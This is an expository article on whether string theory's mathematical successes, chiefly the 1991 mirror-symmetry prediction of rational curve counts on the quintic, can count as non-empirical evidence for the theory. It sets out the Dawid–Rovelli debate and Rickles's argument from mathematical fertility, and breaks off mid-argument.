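# Non-empirical theory assessment in physics: can success in mathematics count as evidence for a theory that is hard to test?

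## What is non-empirical theory assessment, and why did string theory make it contentious?

Non-empirical theory assessment means judging how likely a scientific theory is to be right from evidence that the theory itself does not predict. Scientists ordinarily test a theory by checking its predictions. For example, general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts the angle by which starlight bends as it passes the sun, and astronomers' measurements of that angle count for or against the theory. A physicist might also trust a theory of particles because thirty years of searching have turned up no serious rival. That is evidence of a kind, but the theory does not predict how many rivals physicists will think of. The philosopher Richard Dawid calls such evidence "non-empirical" and, in later papers, "meta-empirical".

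Physicists have always relied on reasons like these. The physicist Carlo Rovelli, a critic of Dawid, acknowledges this in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016). He points out that Kepler trusted the Copernican system before it predicted better than Ptolemy's, and that Einstein trusted general relativity before anyone had seen starlight bend. For most of the twentieth century, this practice did little harm and drew little notice because a decisive experiment was normally only a few years away, as Dawid (2017) explains in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*. String theory has now gone for decades without such an experiment, yet many of its experts still trust it. According to Rovelli, Joseph Polchinski, one of the most prominent, put the probability that it is correct at 98.5 per cent.

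### String theory in outline

Physics has two basic theories that do not fit together. General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time. Quantum field theory describes the other three forces and all the known particles, and its tested form is the standard model of particle physics. When physicists try to build a quantum theory of gravity by the usual method, they get infinite answers. Polchinski (2015), in *String theory to the rescue*, explains that the problem arises at short distances. In a quantum process that takes place over a distance $d$, the strength of gravity is roughly $(l_P/d)^2$, where $l_P$ is the tiny Planck length. This strength grows without limit as $d$ shrinks, and point particles can come arbitrarily close together.

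String theory replaces point particles with strands and loops so short that from any ordinary distance they look like points. A string can vibrate in many ways, and each looks from afar like a particle with its own mass, charge and spin (built-in angular momentum). Because a string has some length, its interactions spread out over a small region and the infinities do not arise in the same way.

String theory began as a theory of hadrons, the family of particles that includes protons and neutrons. In 1968 Gabriele Veneziano found a formula for their behaviour, and other physicists soon realised that it described vibrating strings. The theory failed to describe hadrons, in part because its equations always yielded a massless particle of spin two, which matched no known hadron. *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory* (Rickles 2010) describes how Tamiaki Yoneya, and independently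 Joël Scherk and John Schwarz, turned this defect into the theory's main attraction. Physicists expect the graviton, the hypothetical quantum unit of gravity, to be a massless particle of spin two. Every consistent string theory contains such a particle, and general relativity along with it, so the 1996 review *String Duality* could say that the theory in a sense predicts gravity.

The versions of string theory that can include matter as well as forces agree with special relativity only in ten dimensions, nine of space and one of time. Since people observe only four, theorists suppose that the other six are curled up at every point of space, too tightly to notice, much as a garden hose looks like a line from far away. The usual candidates for the curled-up dimensions are Calabi–Yau spaces, six-dimensional shapes that meet the theory's strict geometrical requirements. Their geometry determines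 which particles and forces appear in the four large dimensions.

Wolchover (2026), in *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?*, gives the number of ways to curl up the extra dimensions as at least $10^{500}$. Polchinski more cautiously calls the figure a stand-in for a count that nobody can yet make properly. It comes from raising a small whole number to a large power. For example, ten possible settings for each of 500 independent quantities would produce it. Each configuration amounts to a universe with its own particles and forces, and nobody knows which, if any, is ours.

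### Why it is hard to test

The Planck length follows from three constants of nature: the speed of light $c$, the gravitational constant $G$ and Planck's constant $\hbar$, which sets the scale of quantum effects.

$$l_P = \sqrt{\frac{\hbar G}{c^3}} = 1.6 \times 10^{-33}\ \text{cm}$$

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, the most powerful particle accelerator, resolves distances of about $10^{-17}$ cm, which is still sixteen powers of ten larger than the Planck length. Polchinski estimates that physicists needed some 300 years to gain four powers of ten, from what an optical microscope shows down to the atom, and a little over a century to gain the next nine. At the LHC's distances, $(l_P/d)^2$ is about $10^{-32}$, so the effects of quantum gravity on the collisions are too small to see.

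Probing shorter distances takes higher energies. *Status of Superstring and M-Theory* (2008) puts the energy that corresponds to the Planck length at about $10^{19}$ GeV, where one GeV is roughly the energy in the mass of a single proton. The LHC has collided protons at 13,600 GeV, which is too low by a factor of about $10^{15}$. The gap in length is a little wider because only part of a proton's energy goes into any one collision of its constituents. With magnets of the same strength, a ring collider has to grow in proportion to its energy, so the LHC's 27-kilometre ring would have to be nearly 3,000 light years round to reach the Planck energy.

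These figures may not hold, because the length of a string need not equal the Planck length. *Does Quantum Gravity Happen at the Planck Scale?* (2025) stresses that the string length is a free parameter. Its ratio to the Planck length depends on how strongly strings interact, so strings could show up at much lower energies. *Status of Superstring and M-Theory* says that experimenters have reason to look for them at the LHC, though its author "would be astonished" if they appeared. In 2015 Polchinski reported that searches for large extra dimensions and low-energy strings had found nothing.

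Better machines would not remove the whole difficulty. The laws we observe depend on how the six dimensions curl up, so a physicist who wants to predict a quantity such as the mass of the electron must first find the right configuration among the $10^{500}$ or so. The theory is also unfinished. Physicists can calculate with it by successive approximations in certain cases, but they do not have its full equations.

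### Two meanings of "confirmed"

Dawid argues in the language of Bayesian probability, which treats a degree of belief as a number between 0 and 1 and supplies a rule for revising it. For a hypothesis $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$, Bayes' rule is

$$P(H|E) = \frac{P(E|H)\,P(H)}{P(E|H)\,P(H) + P(E|\neg H)\,P(\neg H)}$$

Here $P(H)$ is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence (the prior), and $P(H|E)$ is its probability afterwards (the posterior). $P(E|H)$ and $P(E|\neg H)$ are the probabilities of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Evidence confirms a hypothesis, in the Bayesian sense, when the posterior is higher than the prior. For a hypothesis that is neither certain nor ruled out, this happens exactly when the evidence is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

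Suppose someone in a windowless office thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is raining. A colleague then arrives with an umbrella, which the colleague brings on 90 per cent of rainy occasions and 30 per cent of dry ones. The probability of rain is now $0.18/(0.18+0.24)$, or about 43 per cent. The umbrella has more than doubled the probability of rain, and so has confirmed the hypothesis that it is raining, even though dry weather is still more likely.

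An ordinary experimental test is a simple case of the same rule. If a theory strictly implies a result, then $P(E|H)=1$, and observing the result raises the theory's probability unless the theory or the result was already considered certain. Dawid describes the mechanism as elimination, in which the measurement rules out rivals that implied a different result and their probability is divided among the remaining theories. Evidence that a theory does not predict cannot work so directly, so anyone who uses it needs to explain why that evidence would be more likely if the theory were right.

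When most physicists call a theory "confirmed", they mean that experiments have settled the matter beyond reasonable doubt, which Dawid calls "conclusive confirmation". The Bayesian sense is much weaker. Rovelli illustrates the gap with an absurd example, in which seeing one Chinese person at Piccadilly Circus confirms, in the Bayesian sense, that most Londoners are Chinese. He complains that some string theorists were all too happy to hear that their theory had plenty of confirmation, and that Dawid did little to clarify which kind he meant. For Rovelli, the distinction between established and speculative theories is what makes science useful, since people stake their lives on Newtonian mechanics every day and nobody sensible would do so on string theory.

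Dawid's 2017 paper responds directly to the complaint. He states that non-empirical confirmation is never conclusive in science as we know it, that no such case has occurred in any field, and that readers who dislike the word "confirmation" may substitute "assessment". But the dispute was only partly about the word. Dawid also considers bare Bayesian confirmation too weak to be interesting, since even the smallest rise in probability counts. He wants to defend *significant* confirmation, meaning evidence strong enough to lead people with quite different starting opinions to assign a theory a substantial probability. Both men accept that only experiment can establish a theory. They disagree about how close a theory can get to being established without experiment, and the definition of confirmation doesn't settle that question.

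### Viability and underdetermination

Dawid asks how probable it is that a theory is *viable*, rather than true. A theory is viable if its predictions agree with all the data that could possibly be collected in a stated regime, such as collisions up to a given energy. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is viable for bridges and footballs but not for particles moving near the speed of light.

His main reason is that the most successful theories in physics are, strictly speaking, not true. The standard model leaves out gravity, and its predictions come from the first few terms of a series that physicists strongly suspect does not converge. A strict philosopher might give such a theory a probability of zero, and then no evidence could raise it, because the numerator in Bayes' rule is zero when $P(H)=0$. A practical reason is that experimenters can agree on a threshold of statistical significance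 without estimating the absolute probability of a theory. Non-empirical arguments have no such threshold, so their defenders must make a fairly high absolute probability plausible, and philosophers disagree too much about truth for that to work. Using viability also rules out confirming theories that predict nothing, because they are trivially viable and no argument can make them more so.

Huggett (2014), reviewing Dawid's *String Theory and the Scientific Method*, describes the change as a move from absolute truth to the next layer of phenomena that experiments will uncover. This makes Dawid's claim more modest than it first sounds, but still hard to test. The layer at which string theory makes distinctive predictions probably lies near the Planck scale, so to claim that the theory is viable there is to claim that it agrees with data nobody knows how to collect.

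A theory can fit every measurement so far and fail the next one, because other theories may fit the same measurements but predict different results for future tests. Dawid calls the existence of such alternatives scientific underdetermination. He gives an example in a 2017 letter to the journal *Inference*, *Non-Empirical But Scientific*. In the late 1990s two groups measured the brightness of distant exploding stars and concluded that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Physicists accepted the measurements but spent several years working through other explanations before they agreed on the conclusion.

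Underdetermination matters to Dawid because trusting a theory's untested predictions assumes that underdetermination is limited. If countless good theories fitted the data equally well, physicists would have to be very lucky to have found the one that keeps working. This is a bigger worry for quantum gravity than for exploding stars. As Huggett notes, no puzzling experimental result drives the search for a theory of quantum gravity. Physicists seek one because general relativity and quantum mechanics both succeed and sometimes apply to the same situation, so the data provide little guidance on how to combine them.

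### How the dispute developed

Dawid spent time at Berkeley in the late 1990s, when it was a centre of string theory, and wondered why the people around him felt so sure of a theory with no experimental support. He moved into philosophy to find out, according to Quanta Magazine's *A Fight for the Soul of Science*. His 2013 book *String Theory and the Scientific Method* defends their confidence with three arguments: nobody has found an alternative, similar theories have succeeded before, and the theory explains things it wasn't built to explain.

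The physicists George Ellis and Joe Silk replied in *Nature* in December 2014 with *Defend the integrity of physics* (Ellis and Silk 2014). They accused Dawid of "moving the goalposts", insisted that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, and worried that looser standards would help those who attack climate science and evolution. They report correctly that Dawid equates confirmation with a rise in probability, but a few lines later they have him concluding that string theory "should be taken to be valid". That is a much stronger claim, and more than Dawid claims in 2017. They also called for a conference.

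They got one a year later, when about a hundred physicists and philosophers met in Munich from 7 to 9 December 2015 for a workshop called "Why Trust a Theory?", which Dawid organised. David Gross, a Nobel laureate and supporter of string theory, opened it by blaming the difficulty of testing on a "fact of nature". He said that probing smaller distances takes machines with more energy, and their cost rises out of control. Rovelli pressed his objection to the word "confirmed", and the meeting made some progress on this point. Ellis told Quanta Magazine afterwards that the string theorists present had acknowledged that their theory was not confirmed in the sense of verified. Ellis softened his position further in his reply to Dawid's letter in *Inference*, granting that support for a theory can build up before any observation. He did not change his position on the multiverse, the hypothesis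 that other universes exist beyond the reach of any telescope.

String theorists have become quieter in public. In 2014 Huggett asked why their claims had grown less bold when nothing had discredited their methods. In a more recent essay, *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, Dawid attributes the change to their mistaken expectation in the 1990s that they would soon complete the theory. Most now defend it as worth working on and say less about whether it is correct. Dawid still maintains that the arguments for its viability "don't look weaker today than 25 years ago". Rovelli, by contrast, counts the LHC's failure to find supersymmetric particles, the heavier partners of known particles that many string theorists expected, as a heavy blow to the theory's probability. Specialists' opinions seem to have changed less than their public tone. In March 2026 Wolchover wrote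 that the typical high-energy theorist at a prestigious university still gives string theory a good chance of being at least partly correct.

### Two defences of trust

Rickles and Dawid both defend this confidence, but on different evidence. Rickles points to surprising mathematical claims that physicists reached by working on strings and that turned out to be correct. His main example is mirror symmetry, the equivalence of the string physics on two geometrically different Calabi–Yau spaces. He calls this capacity to lead to new and correct mathematics "mathematical fertility", and he takes it as evidence for the physical framework behind the results. Dawid draws on the research process: how the search for rival theories has gone, how comparable theories fared when experiments tested them, and what else the theory turned out to explain.

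A reader can accept either defence and reject the other, and Dawid comes close to doing so. He doubts that anyone has yet found a reason to expect fertile mathematics from viable theories in particular, though he does not rule out that someone will. His reason is that thinking about a world more complicated than ours might produce even more fertile mathematics.

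## What did string theory predict about counting curves, and how was the prediction checked?

The mathematical success that Rickles relies on most dates from 1991, when the physicists Philip Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa, Paul Green and Linda Parkes used string theory to predict how many curves of each degree lie on a particular Calabi–Yau space. Mathematicians already knew the first two numbers. The third contradicted a count that two mathematicians had made by computer, and the physicists turned out to be right.

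### Two spaces with the same physics

Mathematicians describe the six dimensions of a Calabi–Yau space with three complex coordinates, since each complex number consists of two real numbers. Eugenio Calabi conjectured that a large class of these spaces exists, and Shing-Tung Yau proved it in 1976. *String Theory and the Geometry of the Universe's Hidden Dimensions* (Yau and Nadis, 2011) describes them as closed universes that have gravity but no matter.

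These spaces can vary in size and in shape. The simplest relative of a Calabi–Yau space is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which one can make by gluing together the opposite edges of a parallelogram. Enlarging the parallelogram without changing its angles changes the torus's size. Tilting it without changing its area changes what mathematicians call its complex structure, or loosely its shape. A Calabi–Yau space can have many independent parameters of each kind. The number $h^{1,1}$ counts the size parameters and $h^{2,1}$ counts the shape parameters. Together they fix the Euler number, a standard measure of how a space is put together:

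$$\chi = 2\,(h^{1,1} - h^{2,1})$$

In the simplest string models, half the absolute value of the Euler number $\chi$ is the number of generations, or repeated families, of matter particles. Experiments have found three. Reversing the sign of $\chi$ only exchanges families with antifamilies, which doesn't change the physics. Candelas told the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute (SMRI, 2024) that this made physicists wonder whether Calabi–Yau spaces come in pairs with opposite Euler numbers. He said, "It was a weak argument, but it turned out to be true."

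Whitcher, in *From Strings to Mirrors*, gives a better argument, which starts from a choice of sign in the equations for a string. The choice makes no difference to the physics, but it decides which of the theory's quantities go with the sizes of the space and which go with its shape. If both choices are legitimate, there ought to be a second space, the mirror, with the same string physics but with sizes and shapes exchanged. For a space $M$ and its mirror $W$,

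$$h^{1,1}(W) = h^{2,1}(M), \qquad h^{2,1}(W) = h^{1,1}(M)$$

A simpler case makes it easier to see how strings could fail to tell two spaces apart. Suppose that one dimension is a circle of radius $R$, measured in units of the string length. A string can move around the circle, and quantum mechanics allows only momenta of $n/R$ for whole numbers $n$. Unlike a particle, it can also wind around the circle $m$ times, which takes energy in proportion to $mR$. Its total energy satisfies

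$$E^2 = M^2 + \left(\frac{n}{R}\right)^2 + (mR)^2$$

where $M$ collects whatever does not depend on the circle. Replacing $R$ with $1/R$ and swapping $n$ with $m$ gives back the same list of energies, so a circle of radius 10 and a circle of radius 1/10 are the same place as far as strings are concerned. Rickles presents mirror symmetry as a generalisation of this equivalence to spaces that differ even in their topology.

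Morrison, in *Mirror symmetry and rational curves on quintic threefolds*, a guide for mathematicians dated July 1991, reviews the evidence available at the time. Brian Greene and Ronen Plesser had constructed explicit mirror pairs by a physical argument. Candelas, Monika Lynker and Rolf Schimmrigk had computed the two numbers for about 6,000 types of Calabi–Yau space, and the plot was very nearly symmetric under their exchange. Morrison also points out that not every Calabi–Yau space can have a mirror. Some have $h^{2,1}=0$, so a mirror would need $h^{1,1}=0$, but every Calabi–Yau space has at least one size. Rickles's statement that every such space has a mirror is therefore a little too strong.

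### Counting curves on the quintic

Candelas and his colleagues worked with the quintic, the simplest six-dimensional Calabi–Yau space. Five complex coordinates $x_1,\dots,x_5$ describe each point, and coordinates that differ only by an overall factor describe the same point. The quintic consists of the points where a polynomial whose terms all have degree five equals zero.

The quintic has a single size, so $h^{1,1}=1$. Its shape depends on the polynomial's 126 coefficients. Changes of coordinates account for 25 of these, which leaves $h^{2,1}=101$. The Euler number is $2(1-101)=-200$. By the rule above, this would give a world with 100 generations of matter, so the quintic is not a candidate for our own extra dimensions, but physicists chose it because they could calculate with it.

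Mathematicians had been interested in the quintic for longer, because of the curves it contains. A curve is *rational* if its coordinates can all be written as polynomials in a single parameter. Its *degree* $d$ is the number of points where it meets a typical flat slice of the surrounding space. Lines have degree 1, conics (such as circles and ellipses) degree 2, and twisted cubics degree 3. The old problem is to find $n_d$, the number of rational curves of degree $d$ on the quintic.

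Counting equations and unknowns shows why one might expect a finite answer. Five polynomials of degree $d$ have $5(d+1)$ coefficients between them. One of these is only an overall factor, and three more affect only how the parameter runs along the curve, so $5d+1$ unknowns remain. Substituting the five polynomials into the equation of the quintic gives a polynomial of degree $5d$ in the parameter. The curve lies on the quintic if all $5d+1$ coefficients of that polynomial are zero, so there are as many equations as unknowns for every $d$.

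This argument doesn't give the number, and it fails for special quintics. The most symmetric one, $x_1^5+x_2^5+x_3^5+x_4^5+x_5^5=0$, contains infinitely many lines. For any $a$, $b$ and $c$, not all zero, with $a^5+b^5+c^5=0$, the points $(s,-s,at,bt,ct)$ form a line on it, and infinitely many different lines arise this way. Mathematicians therefore ask about a general quintic, whose coefficients satisfy no special relations.

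Hermann Schubert found the number of lines, 2,875, in the nineteenth century, and according to Candelas he did so twice, by different methods. A personal computer can now calculate that number, and many larger ones, in a few seconds using the formulas in *Two Formulas for the Number of Lines on Complex Projective Hypersurfaces* (2024). Sheldon Katz proved in 1986 that there are 609,250 conics. Nobody had a general method for higher degrees, which is why Cox (2020), in *Introduction to Classical Mirror Symmetry*, calls the 1991 predictions from degree three upwards "mind-blowing".

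### How a mirror makes the problem easier

A moving string sweeps out a surface, and in quantum theory physicists add up contributions from all the surfaces it could sweep out. Some of these surfaces wrap around a rational curve in the extra dimensions, and each one that does adds a small correction, called an instanton correction. A physical quantity that includes all these corrections therefore contains information about how many rational curves there are.

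The quantity that Candelas and his colleagues used is a Yukawa coupling, which measures how strongly three particles interact. For the particles associated with the size of the quintic, the coupling $K$ equals 5 plus one correction for every degree from 1 upwards. The correction for degree $d$ is

$$\frac{q^d}{1-q^d}\times d^3 n_d$$

The variable $q$ shrinks towards zero as the quintic grows. At $q=0$ only the classical value, 5, remains, which is the number of points where three flat slices of the quintic meet. A curve of degree $d$ has $d$ times the area of a line, so its correction starts at $q^d$. The factor $d^3$ appears because each of the three particles can attach at any of the $d$ points where the curve meets a slice. The fraction $q^d/(1-q^d)$ equals $q^d+q^{2d}+q^{3d}+\dots$, and the later terms come from strings that wrap the same curve twice, three times and so on.

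This formula cannot be used alone to count curves, because finding $K$ from it requires knowing the $n_d$. Mirror symmetry gives another way to find $K$. On the mirror space, the same coupling belongs to particles associated with shape, and couplings of that kind receive no quantum corrections. De la Ossa told SMRI that the group calculated the coupling classically on the mirror space, then translated it to get the quantum answer on the original space.

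To build the mirror, one starts with the quintics

$$x_1^5+x_2^5+x_3^5+x_4^5+x_5^5 - 5\psi\, x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5 = 0$$

Each has 125 symmetries, which multiply the coordinates by fifth roots of 1. If we treat points related by these symmetries as a single point and then smooth out the resulting sharp places, we get a space with $h^{1,1}=101$ and $h^{2,1}=1$. Its one remaining shape parameter is $\psi$.

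### Deriving the first number

It is convenient to replace $\psi$ with $z = 1/(5\psi)^5$. The coupling is then

$$K = \frac{5}{(1-3125z)\,w^2}\left(\frac{q}{z}\frac{dz}{dq}\right)^3$$

The factor $1-3125z$ vanishes when $\psi^5=1$, where the mirror space develops a singular point. The function $w$ is a *period*, which one gets by integrating a natural quantity over a closed three-dimensional piece of the mirror. It has an explicit series:

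$$w = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\frac{(5n)!}{(n!)^5}\,z^n = 1 + 120z + 113{,}400z^2+\dots$$

The expression in brackets translates from $z$, the shape of the mirror, to $q$, the size of the quintic. The relation between them comes from the ratio of two periods and begins $q = z + 770z^2 + \dots$

To find $n_1$ we need only the terms of first order in $q$. Inverting the last series gives $z = q - 770q^2+\dots$, and then

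$$\frac{1}{1-3125z} = 1+3125q+\dots, \qquad \frac{1}{w^2} = 1-240q+\dots$$

$$\frac{q}{z}\frac{dz}{dq} = (1+770q+\dots)(1-1540q+\dots) = 1-770q+\dots$$

The cube of the last expression is $1-2310q+\dots$ Multiplying everything together,

$$K = 5\,\bigl[1+(3125-240-2310)\,q+\dots\bigr] = 5 + 2875q + \dots$$

In the formula with the curve counts, the coefficient of $q$ is $n_1$. So $n_1=2875$, which is Schubert's number, although the calculation involved no lines on a quintic.

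The next term in the series is $4{,}876{,}875\,q^2$. Strings that wrap a line twice contribute 2,875 to this coefficient and conics contribute $2^3n_2$, so $n_2 = (4{,}876{,}875-2{,}875)/8 = 609{,}250$, which agrees with Katz's result. The next coefficient is 8,564,575,000. Triple wrappings of lines contribute 2,875 and cubics contribute $3^3n_3$, so $n_3 = 317{,}206{,}375$. The same method works for any degree, and for degree ten the physicists predicted a number with thirty digits.

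The prediction was not strictly deduced from string theory. It assumed that the quintic and its supposed mirror have the same physics. It also depended on the factor $1/(1-q^d)$, for which, Morrison reports, the physicists had only a rough derivation because the full calculation was too hard. Finding $n_d$ requires dividing by $d^3$, and they were reassured that each division gave a whole number, since a wrong formula would probably have produced fractions. They considered this better evidence than the agreement with the two known counts.

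If the remainders had been random, the probability that every division from degree two to degree ten would leave no remainder would have been $1/(10!)^3$, or about $2\times10^{-20}$. Coincidence is therefore very unlikely, but the numbers might still not count curves, because a function of this kind could have whole-number coefficients for some other reason. Morrison found that the arguments had "a rather numerological flavor". The formula still had to be checked against a number that nobody had used to build it.

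### The disagreement over cubics

At about the same time, the Norwegian mathematicians Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme counted the cubics by computer and got roughly 2.68 billion, more than eight times the physicists' number.

The two sides debated at a meeting Yau had organised in Berkeley, and he and Nadis describe the debate as "somewhat tense". Candelas recalls that people took sides by profession. Algebraic geometers understood Ellingsrud and Strømme's method and trusted them to have applied it correctly, whereas the physicists' formula had no basis in mathematics that a geometer would recognise. Physicists replied that anyone could read the 1991 paper and see how the answer came out. The fields were so distant then that, according to Candelas, some mathematicians would talk to physicists only behind a closed office door.

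Ellingsrud and Strømme eventually found an elementary mistake in one of their programs, and correcting it changed their answer to 317,206,375. The geometer Herb Clemens sent Candelas and de la Ossa an email that read "Physics wins." Yau and Nadis remember the disagreement lasting a few months, while Candelas remembers it lasting a year. Morrison's guide still refers to the disagreement in a sentence expressing regret about "difficulties with $n_3$", followed by the words "Not any more!!"

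In *Bott's formula and enumerative geometry* (1994), Ellingsrud and Strømme counted the cubics again by a different method. This second count makes it hard to believe that they had looked for errors only until they reached the number others expected. The twisted cubics in the space around the quintic form a 16-dimensional family, and the number that lie on the quintic equals a certain integral over this family. Rescaling the coordinates moves most cubics but leaves a finite number of degenerate ones fixed. A formula that Raoul Bott published in 1967 replaces the integral with a sum that has one fraction for each fixed cubic.

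The sum is again 317,206,375. They also applied the method to four other Calabi–Yau spaces, for which Anatoly Libgober and Jeremy Teitelbaum had used mirror symmetry to predict the number of cubics, and all four predictions were correct. One of these spaces, for example, contains 15,655,168 cubics. The calculation uses no string theory, so it checks the predictions independently and makes it very implausible that the quintic prediction was correct by luck.

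### Proofs of the formula

Agreement at degree three left infinitely many higher degrees unchecked. In 1994 Maxim Kontsevich found a way to compute the number for any given degree by counting maps from a sphere into the quintic, including degenerate ones, whereas earlier methods had counted the curves themselves. But computing degrees one at a time could not prove the physicists' formula for all of them. Alexander Givental gave a general proof in 1996, and Bong Lian, Kefeng Liu and Yau gave another in 1997. Lian, Liu and Yau have maintained that Givental's paper had gaps, although Yau and Nadis credit both teams with independent proofs.

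Both proofs begin with the curve-counting numbers of the quintic, defined without reference to a mirror or to strings. They use the symmetries of the surrounding space, much as Bott's formula does, to reduce the problem to contributions from fixed points. They then show that a series built from the curve counts turns into a series like $w$ under the same change of variable, from $z$ to $q$, that the physicists had used.

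Physicists proposed the theorem, including the formula, the series and the change of variable, none of which mathematicians had had reason to look for. Neither proof sums over the paths of strings or assumes that mirror spaces have the same physics, so the reasons for believing the theorem did not come from physics. Rickles acknowledges in a footnote that mathematicians made the formula rigorous with techniques "external to string theory".

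The theorem is also narrower than the physical claim behind it. The two teams proved a statement about numbers, not that every physical quantity agrees on the two spaces, although Yau and Nadis call the result "a rigorous mathematical proof of mirror symmetry". In 1995, Andrew Strominger, Yau and Eric Zaslow proposed a conjecture that would explain geometrically why mirror pairs exist. Yau and Nadis reported in 2011 that mathematicians had proved it only in special cases.

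The numbers also do not always count curves in the ordinary sense, as Katz pointed out early on in a 1992 talk, *Rational Curves on Calabi-Yau Threefolds*. A particular quintic may contain infinitely many curves, and the physicists had actually calculated a path integral, the quantum sum over surfaces. Mathematicians now express the results as Gromov–Witten invariants, which count maps into a space and do not change when the space deforms. Clader's *Curve-Counting and Mirror Symmetry* explains that these invariants need not be whole numbers on the quintic, because a map can wrap a curve several times. In degree two, the invariant is $609{,}250 + 2{,}875/8$, because each of the 2,875 lines adds $1/8$ for its double wrappings. Removing these extra contributions gives back the physicists' whole numbers.

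Even those differ from a literal count at degree ten. Of the 229,305,888,887,625 rational curves of degree five, 17,601,000 cross themselves at six points. Each crossing allows another kind of double wrapping, which the formula includes under degree ten, so the predicted number is too high by $6\times17{,}601{,}000$, or about 106 million. This error is tiny in a number of thirty digits, and it is hardly a failure of the physics. But the prediction succeeded partly because mathematicians changed the question. Katz and Morrison (2022), in *Enumerative geometry of the mirror quintic*, accordingly put "counts" in quotation marks when they describe in current terms what the 1991 paper computed.

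Physicists have since made predictions about curves with holes in them. Koehne (2024) reports that their methods had produced predictions for the quintic up to genus 64, meaning curves with up to 64 holes. Mathematicians had confirmed much less, partly because proving such predictions usually takes different tools from the ones that produced them.

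## How is success in mathematics turned into an argument for a physical theory?

The curve count is good evidence that string theory can guide people to correct mathematics. Rickles thinks it also gives physicists a reason to take string theory more seriously as a theory of the physical world, and he suspects that many string theorists already reason this way. The physicist David Olive, for example, wrote that the theory's physical ideas had "gained support" from their startling consequences in pure mathematics. Rickles models his defence of this reasoning on an argument philosophers use to defend science in general.

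### The no-miracles argument

Scientific realists believe that the best scientific theories are at least roughly true, including their claims about things nobody can see, such as electrons. Instrumentalists believe only that such theories are useful for predicting observations. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued that instrumentalists have to accept a "cosmic coincidence". Electrons would explain the trails that appear in a cloud chamber, a box of vapour that makes the paths of charged particles visible, and without electrons it would be very odd that everything happens just as if they existed. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that only realism avoids making the success of science a miracle, and philosophers now call this the no-miracles argument.

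*The 'Miracle Argument' For Scientific Realism* traces this way of reasoning back to Charles Sanders Peirce. We observe a surprising fact, see that it would be expected if some hypothesis were true, and conclude that the hypothesis is true. This is not a valid deduction, because a different hypothesis might make the same fact just as expected.

Critics also accuse realists of ignoring base rates. Suppose that only one theory in 1,000 is roughly true, that true theories always succeed, and that false theories succeed 5 per cent of the time. Of every 1,000 theories, the true one and about 50 false ones will succeed, so a successful theory has only a 2 per cent chance of being true. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, sides with the critics and sees little hope for a purely probabilistic version of the no-miracles argument. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit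 The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) replies that realists meant to defend only "well-established" theories, not every current one.

That reply does not help string theory, which is not well established. But the objection weakens Rickles's argument less than the realist's, because he claims only that mathematical success raises string theory's credibility, and in the example success did raise a theory's probability, from 0.1 to 2 per cent. His argument still requires true theories to succeed mathematically more often than false ones.

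### Mathematics in place of experiment

Rickles does not number his premises, but his argument comes to this:

1. Work on string theory led to surprising mathematical claims, such as the curve counts, that turned out to be correct.
2. Nobody designed string theory to produce these claims. General physical principles picked out the mathematical structures that led to them.
3. It would be a strange coincidence if a framework with this origin kept leading to correct new mathematics and yet had nothing right about physics.
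4. So its mathematical success makes string theory more credible as a physical theory.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the third premise. In Smart's example, electrons cause the trails in the cloud chamber, but strings don't cause the quintic to contain 317,206,375 cubics, since it would contain them even in a universe without strings. The surprising fact must therefore be that physicists reached the theorem by thinking about strings, rather than the theorem itself.

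The second premise is meant to connect that fact to physics. Physicists chose Calabi–Yau spaces not for their beauty but because they wanted the four large dimensions to have a particular symmetry between matter and forces, which restricted the shape of the other six. Rickles quotes Polchinski's description of string theory as a mathematical structure "deeply grounded in physics", and reasons that if physical principles led to such unusually rich mathematics, we can learn something about the physics from its richness.

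String theory's mathematical fertility may show less than Rickles hopes. He observes that every physical theory picks out some mathematical structures, and that string theory differs in how fruitful its structures are. He also notes that the theory's general principles date from its original use as a theory of hadrons, at which it failed. Even if the fertility supports those principles, it doesn't follow that it supports using them to describe gravity. *On Beauty and String Theory* suggests instead that the interesting structure behind string theory may belong to the kind of quantum field theory that describes the known forces, in the regime where those forces are strong, and have nothing to do with unifying physics.

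Rickles borrows another remark from Putnam, who asked how likely it is that people writing down symbols at random would arrive at something consistent, "let alone mathematically fertile". But Putnam was defending mathematics. Liggins (2008), in *Quine, Putnam, and the ‘Quine-Putnam’ indispensability argument*, explains that Putnam took the consistency and fertility of classical mathematics as evidence that it is true. According to the published summary of his talk, *What Is Mathematical Truth?*, Putnam (1975) asked whether mathematics is fertile because it is true "under some interpretation". This is a precedent for treating fertility as a sign of mathematical truth. Extending it to physics takes another argument, which Rickles finds in the work of Willard Van Orman Quine.

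### Turning Quine's argument around

Quine held that an experiment never tests a hypothesis on its own. To derive a prediction, a physicist combines the hypothesis with other physics, assumptions about the instruments and a good deal of mathematics. When the prediction succeeds, the result is evidence for all of these together. Philosophers call this view confirmational holism.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (1998) lays out a well-known argument that numbers and sets exist. The first premise is that we ought to believe in all and only the things that are indispensable to our best scientific theories. The second is that mathematical objects are indispensable to those theories. So we ought to believe in mathematical objects, on the same evidence that persuades us that electrons exist. Philosophers usually credit the argument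 to Quine and Putnam, although Liggins shows that neither held it in this form. Putnam wanted to establish that mathematics is objective, and thought one could accept that without believing in abstract objects.

If a successful experiment can support the mathematics in a theory, Rickles asks, why shouldn't successful mathematics support the physics? He finds it "hard to see what could account for such an asymmetry".

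Probability theory is partly on his side. For a physical theory $T$ and a mathematical claim $M$ of whose truth we are not yet certain,

$$\frac{P(T|M)}{P(T)} = \frac{P(M|T)}{P(M)}$$

because both sides equal $P(T\ \text{and}\ M)/[P(T)P(M)]$. If learning that the theory is true would double our confidence in the mathematical claim, then learning that the claim is true should double our confidence in the theory. Support between two statements always runs both ways.

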